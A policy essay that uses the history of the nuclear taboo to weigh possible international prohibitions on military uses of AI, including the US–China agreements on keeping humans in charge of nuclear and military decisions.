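In August 1945 few American officials thought of the bomb as forbidden. Over the next fifteen years, protest movements and governments without nuclear weapons campaigned to have it treated as a separate and unacceptable kind of weapon. The Soviet Union promoted the same idea in its propaganda because it wanted to make the American advantage unusable. President Eisenhower's government tried to resist, and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained privately in 1953 about the taboo and wanted to break it down. Tannenwald finds that American leaders seriously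 considered using nuclear weapons during the Korean War, were much more inhibited in Vietnam, and hardly considered it in the 1991 Gulf War.

The rival explanation is that leaders feared retaliation. This explains restraint between the superpowers well, but North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Argentina when Britain fought it in 1982. Sceptics answer that North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, that jungle fighting offered few good targets for a nuclear bomb, and that ordinary bombs were enough in Iraq.

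Opinion research also suggests that the taboo is weaker than Tannenwald thinks. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how their country should destroy a terrorist nuclear laboratory. Fewer than one in five preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. However, Tannenwald's account is mainly about leaders, and survey respondents don't face the consequences of the choice they make.

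Dulles's complaint is better evidence that the norm had some effect, because he wanted to be free to use the bomb and thought public opinion prevented that. Deterrence probably explains most of the restraint between nuclear powers, while the norm helped protect countries that couldn't retaliate. If a single controller led in aligned AI, countries without nuclear weapons would again depend on that kind of restraint.

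### What non-use could mean for AI

A government would have to set off a nuclear explosion to break the norm against nuclear use, and everybody would recognise it. AI has more than a billion users, so a norm against using it at all would make no sense. Governments would have to forbid particular uses.

Thomas Schelling explained that the choice of limit matters because enemies in war could settle on "no gas" without talking, while "some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom. A rule against some uses of AI raises the same questions, though a narrow rule raises fewer.

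| Possible prohibition | How clear the line is | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Clear, because a launch is rare and distinct | Perhaps nobody before a launch |
| AI starting a major military operation without a person involved | Vague until governments define "major" and "involved" | The enemy would see the attack but not who approved it |
| AI breaking into a rival's nuclear command network | Fairly clear, although spying looks much like preparing an attack | The rival, if it found the intrusion |
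| AI helping to develop a pathogen as a weapon | Vague, because vaccine research uses some of the same methods | Perhaps nobody until an outbreak |

The United States and China have already agreed that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this in November 2024, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The rule is narrow, and neither leader had to give anything up because both already wanted to keep control of that decision.

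However, the agreement restricts only the final step. A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only an AI system's summary and recommendation still formally makes the decision. Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures to see how much the person contributes to the decision. Russia, which reportedly still maintains the semi-automatic Perimeter system, was not part of the agreement.

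Alignment makes it easier to claim compliance with the rule that a human must decide on any nuclear launch. An aligned system that launched missiles would be carrying out its controller's wishes, so a leader who had set up automatic retaliation a year earlier could claim that a human had decided. To exclude this, the rule would have to require a person to decide after seeing the evidence for that particular launch.

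Trump and Xi tried to widen the rule when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. By Bessent's account in The Straits Times, they agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but he also said the agreement covered only "major" military actions. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese government's published account mentions keeping AI under human control but, according to Centrum.cz, no specific limits on military systems.

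*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. According to Centrum.cz, it is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. An operation with 10,000 drones would need only one decision if a commander could approve all of it, but could require thousands if each strike needed confirmation. An army that fears a faster enemy would prefer the single approval, so the rule is too vague to restrain anybody yet.

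### Whether a norm needs a disaster first

LaRoche and Panda observe that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Photographs of the city and survivors' testimony made the danger of nuclear weapons real to people who knew nothing about physics. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, expects deadly AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also thinks researchers should work out beforehand how such errors could start or prolong a war.

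Governments have sometimes agreed on restraints before a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had used them widely. Both rules have largely held. But in 1899 several European powers promised not to use projectiles that spread poison gas, and armies on both sides used gas in the First World War.

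Early bans seem to last when the weapon offers little that an army can't get otherwise. The bans on orbiting nuclear weapons and blinding lasers have held, but orbiting bombs had few advantages over missiles on the ground, and armies had other ways to disable soldiers. The ban on poison gas failed in the First World War, when gas looked like a way to break the deadlock in the trenches. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons fits the pattern of bans that last, as long as leaders trust their second-strike forces. A ban on letting AI run large drone attacks seems less likely to last, because armies expect to gain a great deal from speed.

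The taboo against using nuclear weapons took years of campaigning after Hiroshima, during which governments and the public came to see the bomb as different from other weapons. In 1955, Eisenhower still said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

People might not blame AI for a disaster caused by aligned AI. If a government used it to design a pathogen or plan a drone massacre, the public would probably blame the government, the pathogen or the drones. The incidents that have alarmed people so far strengthen the case for keeping AI under control, but an obedient system used for conquest would already be under control.

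The first sign that a prohibition is failing might be an argument over its wording. When Germany used chlorine at Ypres in 1915, its defenders argued that the 1899 promise covered only projectiles, and the gas had been released from cylinders. A government accused of letting AI start an attack could reply that the operation wasn't "major", or that an officer had approved the plan the week before.
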